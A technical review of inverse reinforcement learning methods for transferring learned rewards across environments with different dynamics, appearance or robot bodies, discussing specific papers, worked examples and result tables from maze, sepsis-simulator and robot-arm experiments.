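The largest such ratio is the information gain. Suppose the learner has collected 50 units of information about one part of the reward and 2 about another. An environment that offers 5 units about the first part has a gain of 0.1, while one that offers 1 unit about the second has a gain of 0.5, so the algorithm picks the second environment. (The main experiments use a variant that combines the gains across all parts of the reward.)

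The curvature itself depends on the unknown reward, so early estimates of the gain may be poor. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, it requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn.
2. In the active phase, it estimates the reward from all the data so far, picks the environment with the largest estimated gain, gets new demonstrations there, and repeats.

After the warm-up, the guaranteed loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The guaranteed loss for Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The active method's rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments, whereas the guarantee for taking them in turn gets worse as that number grows, because the learner keeps returning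 to environments from which it has little left to learn.

In an environment outside the available set, the loss has an extra term that more demonstrations from that set can't remove. This term comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available ones reveals. If every available floor is dry, for example, the demonstrations can't show how much the expert minds getting wet. Only adding a different kind of environment would reduce this term. A wrong assumption about how randomly the expert acts also leaves an error that more data can't remove.

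The theoretical guarantee does not cover the experiments, which ran for only 100 rounds. With their settings, it would require a warm-up of more than ten million rounds. Villin and colleagues call this bound conservative and set the warm-up to a third of the budget.

### What active selection achieved

One set of experiments used 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals, and the mazes differed only in their walls. Without a warm-up, active selection reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

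The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze with its goals walled off, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random. Its wandering shows that all the reachable cells are equally good, which a demonstration of the expert walking straight to a goal wouldn't show.

In another set of experiments, the learner chose among 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Active selection helped most when some environments were far more distinctive than others, and made no difference when all 10 revealed the same information. Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new environments. The table shows each method's loss, multiplied by 100, in the worst of these after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly diverse" sets, all the training environments differed from one another by similar amounts, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets some stood out.

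| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

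A reward learned in one environment did worse than behavioural cloning in both columns, even though the learner trained a new policy on that reward for every test environment. This contradicts the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a copied policy. The learned reward could depend on actions, so it could include shaping from the old dynamics, and training a new policy on it then optimised for those errors. Behavioural cloning doesn't optimise a learned reward, so it avoided this problem, and some of the copied actions were still good because the expert's reward depended partly on actions. A state-only reward would have left less room for error, but it would not have fitted this expert.

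Using several environments helped most in the evenly diverse sets, where cycling through them reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15. In the unevenly diverse sets, cycling was barely better than cloning, and choosing the environments well mattered more.

RIME (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) trains a single policy to imitate experts from several environments. It performed nearly as well as the multi-environment reward methods in the evenly diverse sets but worse than cloning in the unevenly diverse ones. A single policy can't suit environments that require different actions in the same state.

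Environment design is the closest earlier method. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis introduced it in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It collects demonstrations in environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. They found that this produced more transferable rewards than random environments, but they had no theoretical guarantees. In the table, environment design beats taking the environments in turn only in the unevenly diverse sets. It also takes far more computation than active selection. In round 100 with 10 environments, it has to solve on the order of 1,000 reinforcement learning problems to choose the next environment, while active selection reuses policies it has already trained.

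The warm-up never helped in these tests. In the unevenly diverse sets, spending a third of the budget on it increased the loss in the training environments by about 15%. Choosing all the environments in advance is simpler but worked less consistently. With the random environments it came close to the adaptive version, but with the mazes it did worse than taking each environment in turn.

### Rewards over abstracted states

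The methods described so far require listing every state, which is impossible for a walking robot. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, instead look for state features shared by several versions of a task. In their example, one group of demonstrations comes from a simulated ant with two disabled legs, and another from an ant with a different pair disabled. The legs move differently in the two groups, but the torso moves similarly. A reward based on the torso could therefore also suit an ant with yet another pair disabled.

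Their method, TraIRL, learns these shared features with one encoder and several decoders. The encoder compresses states from every version into the same kind of code, and each decoder reconstructs the states of one version. A variant of f-IRL then learns a reward that makes the learner's codes match the expert's. Gui and Doshi report that rewards learned from two versions of a task could train successful behaviour in a third, on both standard simulated bodies and simulated assistive robots.

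TraIRL assumes that whatever the versions share reflects the task, rather than checking which rewards fit the expert under both sets of dynamics. This assumption could fail if both ants happened to veer left, since TraIRL might then reward veering left. The encoder may also keep information about the legs, because the decoders have to reconstruct the legs' positions.

### Varying the real world

The guarantees in this section apply to problems with a finite number of states, and the largest problems tested had 400 states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave continuous states to future work. Villin and colleagues suggest learning a small set of features with a neural network and measuring information only about the weights on those features, but they haven't tested this.

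Real-world demonstrations also all take place under the same laws of physics. Engineers can't ask a person to demonstrate under different gravity, but they can change the objects, loads and surfaces. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics lab can easily vary an object's mass, friction or starting position, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while the environment changes, provided the expert adapts. Someone who has just received a heavier block may push it as before, and the learner could wrongly infer a preference from this habit.

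Changing a block's mass affects only the moments when the robot or the person touches it. By the earlier count, such a local change leaves most of the ambiguity unresolved. The change may still be enough if the robot will later work with other blocks in the same room, since the remaining ambiguity matters only if it affects decisions there.

The learner also needs the dynamics of each environment in which the expert acts. In the muddy field, the learner infers a false penalty m for mud because the simulator counts the crossing as a single step. Suppose the learner also receives demonstrations from the walker after a tree falls across the detour, and during a dry spell when the mud is firm and takes 1 step to cross.

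| Conditions | Detour, real steps | Short cut, real steps | Walker's odds for the detour | Inferred m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2 | 4 | e² | −3 |
| Fallen tree | 5 | 4 | 1/e | −3 |
| Dry spell | 2 | 1 | 1/e | 0 |

The fallen tree changes the walker's choices but doesn't expose the false penalty, because the simulator is still wrong about the mud in the same way. The dry spell exposes it, because no single value of m fits both wet and dry days.

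Some reward always fits a soft-optimal expert in one environment, however wrong the simulator is, but there may be no single reward that fits the expert in two environments. With 16 states and 4 actions, the two policies give 64 equations for 32 unknown state values, so wrong dynamics will usually leave no exact solution. If the mismatch is too large for limited data to explain, either the simulator is wrong or the expert doesn't behave as the learner assumes.

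## Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Demonstrations under several dynamics can narrow down the reward, but often the expert has acted in only one environment. Economists who infer a firm's costs from its decisions have the same problem, because they can't rerun a market under different conditions. They usually assume a value for part of the reward so that the data determine the rest. The learner must still estimate the rest from a limited number of demonstrations, and errors in the estimate carry over into the policy for the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling those errors.

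Their learner has recordings from the demonstration domain and the new environment but can't interact with either. A soft-optimal expert produced the demonstrations, while the other recordings can come from anyone who tries enough different actions. Neither set includes rewards. The learner explains the expert's choices using transitions from the demonstration domain, so it avoids the false penalty in the muddy field.

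### Fixing the reward of doing nothing

Because shaping leaves one unknown per state, one extra equation per state picks out a single reward. Hao and colleagues use

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

The anchor policy μ gives each action a weight, and g is the weighted average reward that the engineer assumes for each state. The simplest anchor puts all the weight on one action, such as doing nothing, and the engineer often sets that action's reward to zero.

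Comparing policies in the environment where the expert acted requires no anchor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that using log π(a | s) as the reward gives the correct difference in return between any two policies there. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) uses this result to put confidence intervals on such differences. Its method can also predict what the expert would do if some actions were no longer available.

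When the dynamics change, choosing an anchor means assuming something about what the expert wants. In the example with swapped outcomes, L at first leads to the rewarding state X and R to the worthless state Y. Suppose that the only action in either state is to stay put. An engineer who sets the rewards for staying put and for pressing R to zero assumes that X is worthless. The learner can then explain the expert's behaviour only by inferring that pressing L is itself worth 9, so after the swap it presses L and earns nothing. If the engineer instead assumes that staying in X earns 1, the learner infers from the same demonstrations that pressing L is worth nothing, and after the swap it correctly picks R.

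A zero anchor is therefore a poor choice when the goal is to be in a certain state. If a block is resting on its mark, the robot should earn a reward even while doing nothing. A zero anchor is also incompatible with a state-only reward, because if one action in a state earns zero, every action in that state does.

In *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, Gao (2026) calls a prediction normalisation-free only if every equivalent version of the model gives the same prediction. Predictions about new dynamics generally do not meet this condition. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that the usual restrictions cause important biases when transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

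Researchers can sometimes test an anchor with outside data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, re-examined a model of American farmland that assumed some of the costs of switching land use were zero. They used resale prices to measure what the land was worth to its owners, and rejected that assumption. The model predicted the same response to a lasting change in crop returns with or without the assumption, but the two versions predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting.

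### One equation for each environment

With doing nothing as the anchor, Hao and colleagues' expert equation describes the demonstration domain:

q₁(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ₁ E₁[q₁(s′, nothing)].

E₁ averages over next states in the demonstration domain. The function q₁ is the discounted sum of log π − g that an agent would collect by taking action a and then doing nothing forever. It serves only to find the reward:

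r(s, a) = q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, nothing) + g(s).

The planning equation describes the new environment:

q₂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)].

Here V₂ is the soft value of the next state, and the new policy gives higher probability to actions with a higher q₂. The discount factor and the amount of randomness in the policy may also differ in the new environment.

In the swapped example, R replaces doing nothing in A. With the correct anchor, q₁ is −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10 in X and 0 in Y. For L it is −0.0001 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.0001, and for R it is also −9.0001, so both actions have a reward of zero.

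A two-stage estimator solves the expert equation, freezes the resulting reward, and then solves the planning equation. A coupled estimator solves both at once. Let b₁ and b₂ be the residuals of the two equations, meaning the right-hand side minus the left. The coupled estimator looks for the q₁ and q₂ that minimise

(β/2)‖q₁‖² + ½‖q₂‖² + ⟨l₁, b₁⟩ + ⟨l₂, b₂⟩,

while two test functions, l₁ and l₂, try to maximise it. The test functions put weight on state-action pairs where an equation doesn't balance, much as a discriminator looks for differences between two sets of data. The squared terms favour small solutions. With unlimited data, both estimators give the same answer.

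### How coupling cancels the fitting error

Suppose training stops early, when q₁ in X is −9 instead of −10. Then q₁ for L is −8.1001, and the estimated reward for L is 0.9 instead of 0. A two-stage estimator passes this error on to the planning equation.

But the error is detectable because the expert equation no longer balances. In X, the right-hand side is −1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −9.1, which is 0.1 below the left-hand side. A shortfall of 0.1 at every step adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, which is the error in q₁. L reaches X one step later, so L's reward needs a correction of −0.9, which brings it back to 0.

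Hao and colleagues show that solving the equations together makes this correction automatically. Near the solution, the coupled estimator behaves as if the planning equation's residual were

b₂ + (I − Π)(I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹ b₁,

where P₁ describes the transitions in the demonstration domain when the agent does nothing after the current action. The inverse adds up the expert equation's residuals over the discounted future. The factor I − Π subtracts the total for doing nothing, as the formula for the reward does. If q₁ is wrong by e, then b₂ changes by (I − Π)e and the added term changes by −(I − Π)e, so the error cancels.

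The correction is only as good as the estimate of P₁. If the demonstrations are misleading about where actions lead, both estimators are equally affected, as they are by errors in the new environment's transitions. The correction also doesn't remove errors in the estimated probabilities of the expert's actions. Hao and colleagues derive a further term that would cancel the leading part of these errors, but the estimators in their experiment don't use it.

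Coupling also has no first-order advantage over a two-stage estimator that solves the expert equation exactly, because an exact solution leaves no residual to cancel. With a small table of states, finding that solution only requires solving a set of linear equations. Coupling should matter more when q₁ is a neural network that fits the equation imperfectly.

The finite-sample guarantees improve at the same rate for both estimators. The bound on the squared error in q₂ shrinks as the inverse square root of the amount of data, and the bound on the policy's loss shrinks as the inverse fourth root. Halving the bound on the policy's loss therefore takes about 16 times as much data from both environments.

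### The sepsis experiment

Hao and colleagues tested the estimators on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states. Its 8 actions were the possible combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The expert was a soft-optimal policy under a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for two or more abnormal vital signs. In the new environment, an average of 1.5% of the probability moved to different next states. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 ordinary ones, each 20 steps long. The anchor was the reward for giving no treatment.

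The table shows averages over 100 runs with the least random of the three new policies tested. Regret is the return lost compared with the best policy in the new environment. The last column gives results for a coupled estimator that starts from the two-stage solution and learns corrections to it.

| Measure | Two-stage | Coupled | Coupled, from two-stage start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in state values | 83.38 | 6.74 | 6.42 |
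| Squared error in q₂ | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.62 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Coupling cut the squared error in the state values by 92% but the regret by less than 2%. A policy depends only on the differences in q₂ between actions, so if every action's q₂ in some state is 9 too high, the squared error in that state's value is 81 but the policy is still right. Hao and colleagues split the error in the state values into a part due to wrong q₂ values and a part due to choosing actions that differ from the best policy's. For the two-stage estimator, the first part was 82.74 and the second was 0.016. The second part was also about 0.016 for both coupled estimators, so coupling mostly removed errors that barely affected the choice of treatment.

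The two measures also weight states differently. The error in the state values counts all 128 states equally, whereas regret depends mainly on the states that patients often reach. The error in q₂, which is weighted by how often each state-action pair appears in the data, fell by only 41%.

Coupling therefore made little difference to the choice of treatments here. It would help more with predicting how well a policy will do, but those predictions depend heavily on the anchor. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.975, an anchor that is 0.1 too high in every state raises every state value by 4, which is more than the typical error of about 2.6 left after coupling. The experiment couldn't reveal such a mistake because it treated the anchored reward as the true one.

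A good policy also does not guarantee a good reward. The estimator in the last column had the same regret as the other coupled one, but its reward was worse than the two-stage estimator's. When Hao and colleagues removed the penalty on large q₁ by setting β = 0, the policy stayed good but the reward became much less accurate. Coupling fits the reward to one new environment, so an engineer who wants to reuse the reward in a third environment should check it separately.

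The advantage in the new environment persisted when the average shift in the dynamics rose to 8.8%. All the estimators used gradient-based training, although the expert equation here has only 1,024 unknowns, so the experiment doesn't show whether coupling would beat a two-stage estimator that solved the equation exactly.

### What the recordings must cover

The guarantee for the coupled estimator requires both the recordings from the new environment and the expert's demonstrations to cover the states and actions of the best policy there. Covering them with demonstrations becomes harder as the environments differ more. In the changed maze, for example, the best new route runs along a side of the wall that the expert had no reason to visit.

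The demonstrations must also cover what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the expert must do nothing often enough for the learner to estimate the probability of that choice. If the expert does nothing 1% of the time in some state, the error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* is at least 10 times as large as if the expert always did nothing. In the sepsis experiment, the coupled estimator's squared error in q₁ was 0.083 when weighted by the expert's own choices, but 121.8 for giving no treatment. An error in the no-treatment estimate affects the estimated reward of every other action in the same state, because the learner measures each one against no treatment.

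The other main assumption is that the expert is soft-optimal, with a known discount factor and a known amount of randomness. The sepsis expert was constructed to satisfy this assumption. With a real expert, an engineer can infer the reward from the demonstrations only relative to the amount of randomness, and must express any non-zero anchor in the same units.

### From treatments to motor torques

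Hao and colleagues leave continuous states and actions to future work. In principle the equations carry over if integrals replace the sums and the learner estimates a probability density for the expert's actions. But any exact torque has probability zero, so no amount of data would cover a single-action anchor. The anchor would have to be a spread of actions that the expert uses.

Doing nothing is also a bad anchor for many robots. A humanoid with no motor torque falls over, and the expert equation then depends on what happens on the floor, where a skilled demonstrator never goes. Using the expert's own policy as the anchor solves the coverage problem but requires measuring the average reward in each state separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests this in a simulation with 20 actions, where 5,000 extra trajectories recorded outcomes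 but not actions. The squared error in the reward was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for the same method with a correct zero anchor. For a robot, the outcomes might be a person's ratings of how well the task is going.

Skilled operators also vary their movements little, which makes the log π in the expert equation hard to estimate. If the new environment is a simulator, an engineer can generate as many ordinary recordings as needed, but the estimates of the expert's policy and the real dynamics still depend on the demonstrations.

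## Demonstrations that also differ in appearance or body

Most of the methods so far assume that the expert and the learner share their states and actions. A video of a person sliding a block doesn't fit this assumption, because it records pixels instead of joint angles, shows a hand instead of a gripper, and contains no motor commands. Burnwal and colleagues distinguish experts that differ from the learner only in dynamics from morphologically different experts, whose states and actions differ too. When the expert is morphologically different, the robot has no demonstrated states to match, and comparing the real and simulated probabilities of the same transition requires knowing which of the robot's states correspond to which of the expert's.

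Some methods ignore the body and describe the task by what happens to the objects. Others redraw the learner's images to look like the expert's, or learn functions that map one body's states and actions to the other's.

### Rewarding the motion of the object

A hand and a gripper can move a bottle along the same path while holding it quite differently. Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, use this fact to turn a video of a person into a policy for a robot arm:

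1. Engineers film the room for less than two minutes, scan each object with a phone app, and build a photorealistic copy of the scene in a simulator.
2. A depth camera records the person doing the task. Tracking software finds the position and rotation of each object over the course of the video, and a sample of these poses becomes a list of waypoints.
3. A first policy, which has access to the exact simulated state, practises with PPO until it can move the objects through the waypoints.
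4. This policy produces 500 successful simulated runs per task, with varied starting positions, camera angles and lighting.
5. A second policy learns to reproduce the actions in those runs from camera images alone, by behavioural cloning. It then controls the real arm.

Leaving out some smaller terms, for instance for finishing the task, the reward in the third step is

r = [1 − tanh(k × d_hand)] + [1 − tanh(a × d_pos)] + [1 − tanh(b × d_rot)] + 2i.

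Here d_hand is the distance from the gripper to the object, d_pos and d_rot are the distance and angle between the object and the current waypoint, i is the number of that waypoint, and k, a and b are scaling factors. Each bracket falls from 1 towards 0 as its distance or angle grows. When the object reaches a waypoint, the target moves to the next one, so the second and third brackets can drop by almost 2 in total. The last term then rises by 2 to offset this drop. Without it, the robot could get more reward by holding the object just short of a waypoint forever.

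Dan and colleagues wrote this formula themselves and took only the waypoints from the demonstration, so X-Sim specifies its reward instead of inferring it. This avoids the problem in the muddy field, because the formula has no free term that could absorb the simulator's errors. But the engineer has to decide in advance that only object motion matters. The robot earns no reward for a gentle grip, and following the waypoints would make it repeat the tray carrier's detour even on a dry floor.

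The simulator uses default values for mass, friction and stiffness. If these are wrong, the policy may learn pushes that are too hard or too soft for the real table. A policy that watches the scene through a camera can correct some of these errors as they happen. Dan and colleagues suggest, as future work, refining the physics by comparing real and simulated runs.

X-Sim was tested on a physical Franka arm, using videos of real people. Each of the five tasks had ten trials, with partial credit for approaching the object, grasping or rotating it, and finishing. Average progress was about 30% higher than for baselines that copy the hand's movements or transfer a policy from simulation in another way. Copying the hand's path relative to the object worked well in kitchen tasks, where the arm could move much as the person had, but failed on a tabletop where the arm's joints couldn't follow that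 path. For placing a bottle, one minute of human video, not counting the time to scan the scene, led to 90% success, compared with 70% from cloning ten minutes of demonstrations recorded by steering the robot.

Performance depended heavily on the camera angle. A policy trained on images from the side made 83.3% progress when the real camera was also at the side and 23.3% when it was in front. Training on both views raised progress to 96.7% from the side and 80.0% from the front, and gave 53.5% from an angle not used in training. The extra views were easy to produce because the simulator can render a run from any position.

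### Translating images and rewarding predictability

Some tasks, such as running, don't involve moving an object. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) presents XIPER, a method that learns a reward from the whole image. It trains two networks before the learner starts to practise.

The first is a translator, which redraws an image of the learner as it would look in the expert's domain. It trains on images of agents acting at random in both domains, with no pairing between them. The training objective, based on optimal transport, asks for translated images that are indistinguishable as a group from the expert domain's images, while changing each image as little as possible. The second network is a predictor trained on expert videos. Given up to 16 frames, it assigns a probability to the next one. During practice both networks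 stay fixed, and the learner's reward is

r = log p(translated new frame | translated previous frames),

plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

This reward is closely related to those in earlier sections. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to a different next state, and the frames reveal the state. The expert's video then goes from s to s′ as often as the expert chooses the action a that leads there, so log p(s′ | s) equals log π(a | s). For a soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward, this is the expert's reward plus potential shaping. Because the shaping is based on the state the learner actually reaches, it doesn't alter which policies are optimal under the new dynamics. In the example with swapped outcomes, the videos show the expert going from A to X, so the learner gets more reward for reaching X, whichever action takes it there.

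The problem is that the reward, like DARC's correction, penalizes a simulated walker for moves the expert could never make, such as crossing the mud in one step. An expert who hardly varies their path is also uninformative, because nearly every departure from it gets a probability close to zero and the learner can't tell which departures are better.

Yang and colleagues tested XIPER with simulated learners and simulated experts. In eight tasks the expert was orange and the learner grey. In three others the learner had a thicker body, which also changed the dynamics. They report that XIPER had the best final score on 9 of 12 tasks, although they list only 11. The same predictor without a translator did reasonably well when only the colour differed, but very poorly with the thicker bodies.

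They also used a physical Lynx arm. Unlike in most of the work here, the expert videos came from a simulator and the images to be scored came from the real arm. The translator removed cables and other hardware from the images, and on real episodes of random movement the learned reward rose and fell with the true one. They did not train a robot on this reward. Training could still fail, because it pushes a policy toward whatever the reward overrates, including states that random movement rarely reaches.

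### Mapping one body's states and actions to another's

To match commands for a six-jointed arm to commands for a seven-jointed one, the learner needs a map between actions as well as states. An image translator can't match these commands.

Domain adaptive imitation learning, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns such maps from simpler tasks that experts have performed in both domains. Collecting these extra demonstrations takes a lot of work, and Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning (GWIL), which Fickinger and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need them. It measures the distances among the expert's states and among the learner's states, then uses optimal transport to find a matching that preserves those distances. But a movement and its mirror image have the same distances between states, so GWIL, like a learner that matches single states, can't distinguish clockwise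 from anticlockwise movement.

Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, reduce the ambiguity with a small amount of expert data from the learner's own body. By default their method, AdaptDICE, has one such expert trajectory and 60 or 101 others, most of them random. From the other body it has 400 expert trajectories and 2,000 of mixed quality. The learner can't practise, so the method decides how strongly to imitate each action recorded on the learner's own body:

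1. A discriminator compares the one expert trajectory with all the recordings from the same body. Its log odds serve as a reward.
2. A value function for this reward gives each recorded state-action pair a weight, w_own, which is higher for better actions.
3. Two maps, G for states and H for actions, convert the learner's recordings into the other body's terms. They train to make the equation reward(s, a) + γQ(G(s′), H(s′, a′)) = Q(G(s), H(s, a)) hold as nearly as possible, where Q comes from the other body's data.
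4. Looking up the converted pair in the other body's data gives a second weight, w_other.
5. The policy clones the recorded actions, each with weight β × w_other + (1 − β) × w_own.

The equation in the third step constrains the value of the converted state-action pair, but different pairs can have the same value. Suppose Q should be 5. The maps could produce an action with a value of 5 in a state whose value is 5, or an action with a value of 5 in a state whose value is 8. Both satisfy the equation equally well, but w_other depends on the gap between the action's value and the state's value. With the published settings, w_other is 1 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

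The choice of β also has a weakness. Chu and colleagues prove that switching to whichever weight has the smaller average error makes the blend at least as good as the better of the two. In practice they use a smooth version of this rule with estimated errors, since the true errors are unknown. They estimate the error of w_other by its distance from w_own, and the error of w_own by how much it changed in the latest update, smoothed over time. If w_own converges to a wrong value, its estimated error and β both shrink to zero, and the other body's data can no longer correct it.

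The table compares AdaptDICE with versions that use only one of the weights. The first three learners have a limb or limb segment that the other body lacks. In the last three tests, the learner is a UR5e arm and the other body is a Panda arm. Both domains were simulated in every test.

| Task | Both weights | w_own only | w_other only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,290 | 2,534 | 2,039 |
| Ant | 3,673 | 3,922 | 1,048 |
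| Half-cheetah | 4,171 | −2 | −2 |
| Lifting a block | 38.5 | 11.9 | 4.3 |
| Opening a door | 139.5 | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| Wiping a table | 19.7 | 13.9 | 2.9 |

Data from the other body clearly helped on the block and door tasks. It probably helped on the half-cheetah too, although scores varied widely between runs. On the hopper and the ant, the learner did slightly better without it. GWIL failed on almost every task, scoring 9.8 on the hopper, but it was designed for a learner that can practise, whereas Chu and colleagues gave it fixed recordings.

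The AdaptDICE paper also includes tests that change the dynamics directly, doubling the hopper's gravity and cutting the ant's ground friction to a tenth. It reports that AdaptDICE beat the other cross-domain methods in both cases. The other domain's data had not helped with either of these bodies before, so the result is only weak evidence that the maps can cope with a dynamics mismatch. AdaptDICE uses its learned reward only to weight recordings, and the tests don't reuse that reward.

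### When a shared representation loses the task

An older approach to differences in appearance learns a representation in which the two domains look the same. An encoder compresses images from both domains into short codes. A classifier learns to predict which domain each code came from, while the encoder learns to produce codes that the classifier can't tell apart. If this works, a reward based on the codes can't depend on the colour of the arm.

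The classifier, however, can use anything that differs between the domains, including how often the task succeeds. Suppose the block is on its mark in 90% of the frames from a skilled person and in 10% of the frames from a robot that has just started practising. A classifier that looks only at the block identifies the domain correctly 90% of the time. To prevent this, the encoder has to remove the block's position from the codes, which removes the information needed to judge success. For any task, if the codes have exactly the same distribution in both domains, every reward based on them has the same average over the expert's frames as over the robot's failures.

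XIPER's translator avoids the worst of this by comparing random behaviour in one domain with random behaviour in the other. It still relies on random behaviour producing the same mix of states in both domains, which a dynamics mismatch can prevent. For example, if thin poles fall to the left 60% of the time and thick ones only 40%, a translator that matches the two sets of images exactly must redraw a third of the right-leaning thick poles as left-leaning thin ones. The penalty for changing an image discourages such redrawing but conflicts with matching the two sets exactly.

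Losing even a little detail in translation can make an agent fail. Yang and colleagues trained agents with translators of different quality, measured by how closely the translated images resembled the expert domain's. On locomotion tasks that tolerate small errors, a mediocre translator did as well as a good one or better. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, a modest drop in quality made the agent fail completely. A slight error in the pole's angle barely changes the image, but it can reverse the direction in which the cart should move.

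Pairing images preserves information about the task better. After ten runs on the real arm, Dan and colleagues replay the same robot movements in the simulator and match each real frame with its simulated counterpart. They then train the encoder further to give matching frames similar codes and frames from different moments different codes. This discourages the encoder from ignoring the block, because it would then give similar codes to moments that differ mainly in where the block is. The extra training raised progress on the real arm by 8% on average, and by 13% when hanging up a mug. The pairs depend on accurate simulator physics, though, because the simulated block may otherwise end up somewhere else after the same movements.

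Deng and Hanna (2026), in *BIFROST*, turn this difficulty to their advantage. They also replay real actions in a simulator from matching starting points, but their encoder takes in the whole history of observations and actions, and it must meet three requirements:

- A predictor must be able to recover the reward recorded in the real world from the code of either history.
- Each code, together with the next action, must predict the next code.
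- These predictions must be similar for the real and simulated histories.

Suppose a push leaves the real block on its target, but the simulated block slides past. Both histories are labelled with the real reward, so the predictor learns that this push succeeds. A policy trained in the simulator on the predicted reward can then learn the push that works on the real table, even though the simulated block misses. Like the corrected reward in ODIRL, this reward includes the difference in dynamics, so it would mislead a policy trained in a more accurate simulator.

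Deng and Hanna report that policies trained this way worked on physical robots without further training, in one task with a lot of contact and another that involved steering by camera, while methods that only align appearances or pool the data failed. But they learn the reward by fitting recorded rewards, so a demonstration isn't enough unless someone can first score the real task.

### Learning the reward on the robot itself

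If the demonstrations show the same robot that will do the task, an engineer can avoid the mismatch by letting it practise in the real world. The obstacle is the amount of practice that adversarial methods need. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, reduce it by learning a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Their method, MPAIL2, starts with no simulator or pre-trained networks and repeats this cycle:

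1. An encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings into a code. A planner tries out many action sequences in the world model, scores them with the learned reward and value function, and acts on a weighted average of the best.
2. The robot stores what happened, and the encoder and world model train to predict the codes that followed.
3. The reward network trains to score the demonstrated transitions higher than the robot's own, with a penalty that limits how sharply the score can change.
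4. The value function and a policy, which suggests some of the planner's action sequences, train on the new reward.

The third step uses all the stored data, including early failures, which should reduce the forgetting that Luo and colleagues found in GAIL's discriminators. The reward does not influence the encoder. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value function also shape the encoder, the codes collapsed in four of five runs. During the collapse, the reward couldn't distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own data, and the number of successes fell by more than half.

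The table shows success rates on physical Franka and Kinova arms, averaged over three training runs. The method had 10 demonstrations per task (15 for the mug) and received neither rewards nor the demonstrated actions, whereas behavioural cloning received the actions.

| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
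| Picking up and placing an object | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |
| Pushing a block, one fixed camera only | 63% | 59% | 26% |

Learning to pick up and place the object took less than 40 minutes. A reinforcement learning method given both rewards and demonstrated actions never succeeded with the same amount of practice. Han and colleagues tested versions saved during training and chose the best, so those figures somewhat overstate their method's performance. Without such tests, an engineer would get the final version, which has no advantage over cloning on the mug task. The planner is essential, since the success rate for picking and placing was 16% without it.

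They also gave a trained robot demonstrations of the same task in the opposite direction. When pushing, it reached its best performance after 60 episodes, compared with 140 for a robot that started from scratch. However, the final version of the experienced robot reached only 64%, compared with 80% for the new one. For picking and placing, the final versions were almost level, at 47% and 43%. The reward network kept learning from the new demonstrations, so these tests don't show whether the old reward would have worked unchanged.

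A person operated the robot to record the demonstrations, so MPAIL2 has not yet learned from demonstrations performed by a different body. Someone also has to put the objects back after each episode, and a restricted workspace keeps the arm from doing damage.

### Which domain was physically real

In *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead learn a reward from simulated experts and train a policy on it for a million simulated steps. They then fine-tune the encoder and policy on a few real demonstrations by behavioural cloning. On physical arms, the policy's success rate was slightly more than double that of the best method that learned only from recordings (113.3% higher). This is evidence that simulated practice helps, but it doesn't test the learned reward under real physics, because the reward is used only in simulation.

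| Work | Demonstrations | Practice | Final test | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | real people | simulator | real arm | specified, with goals from the video |
| Yang and colleagues, arm test | simulated arm | none | scoring images of a real arm | learned |
| Chu and colleagues | simulated bodies | none | simulated bodies | learned, to weight recordings |
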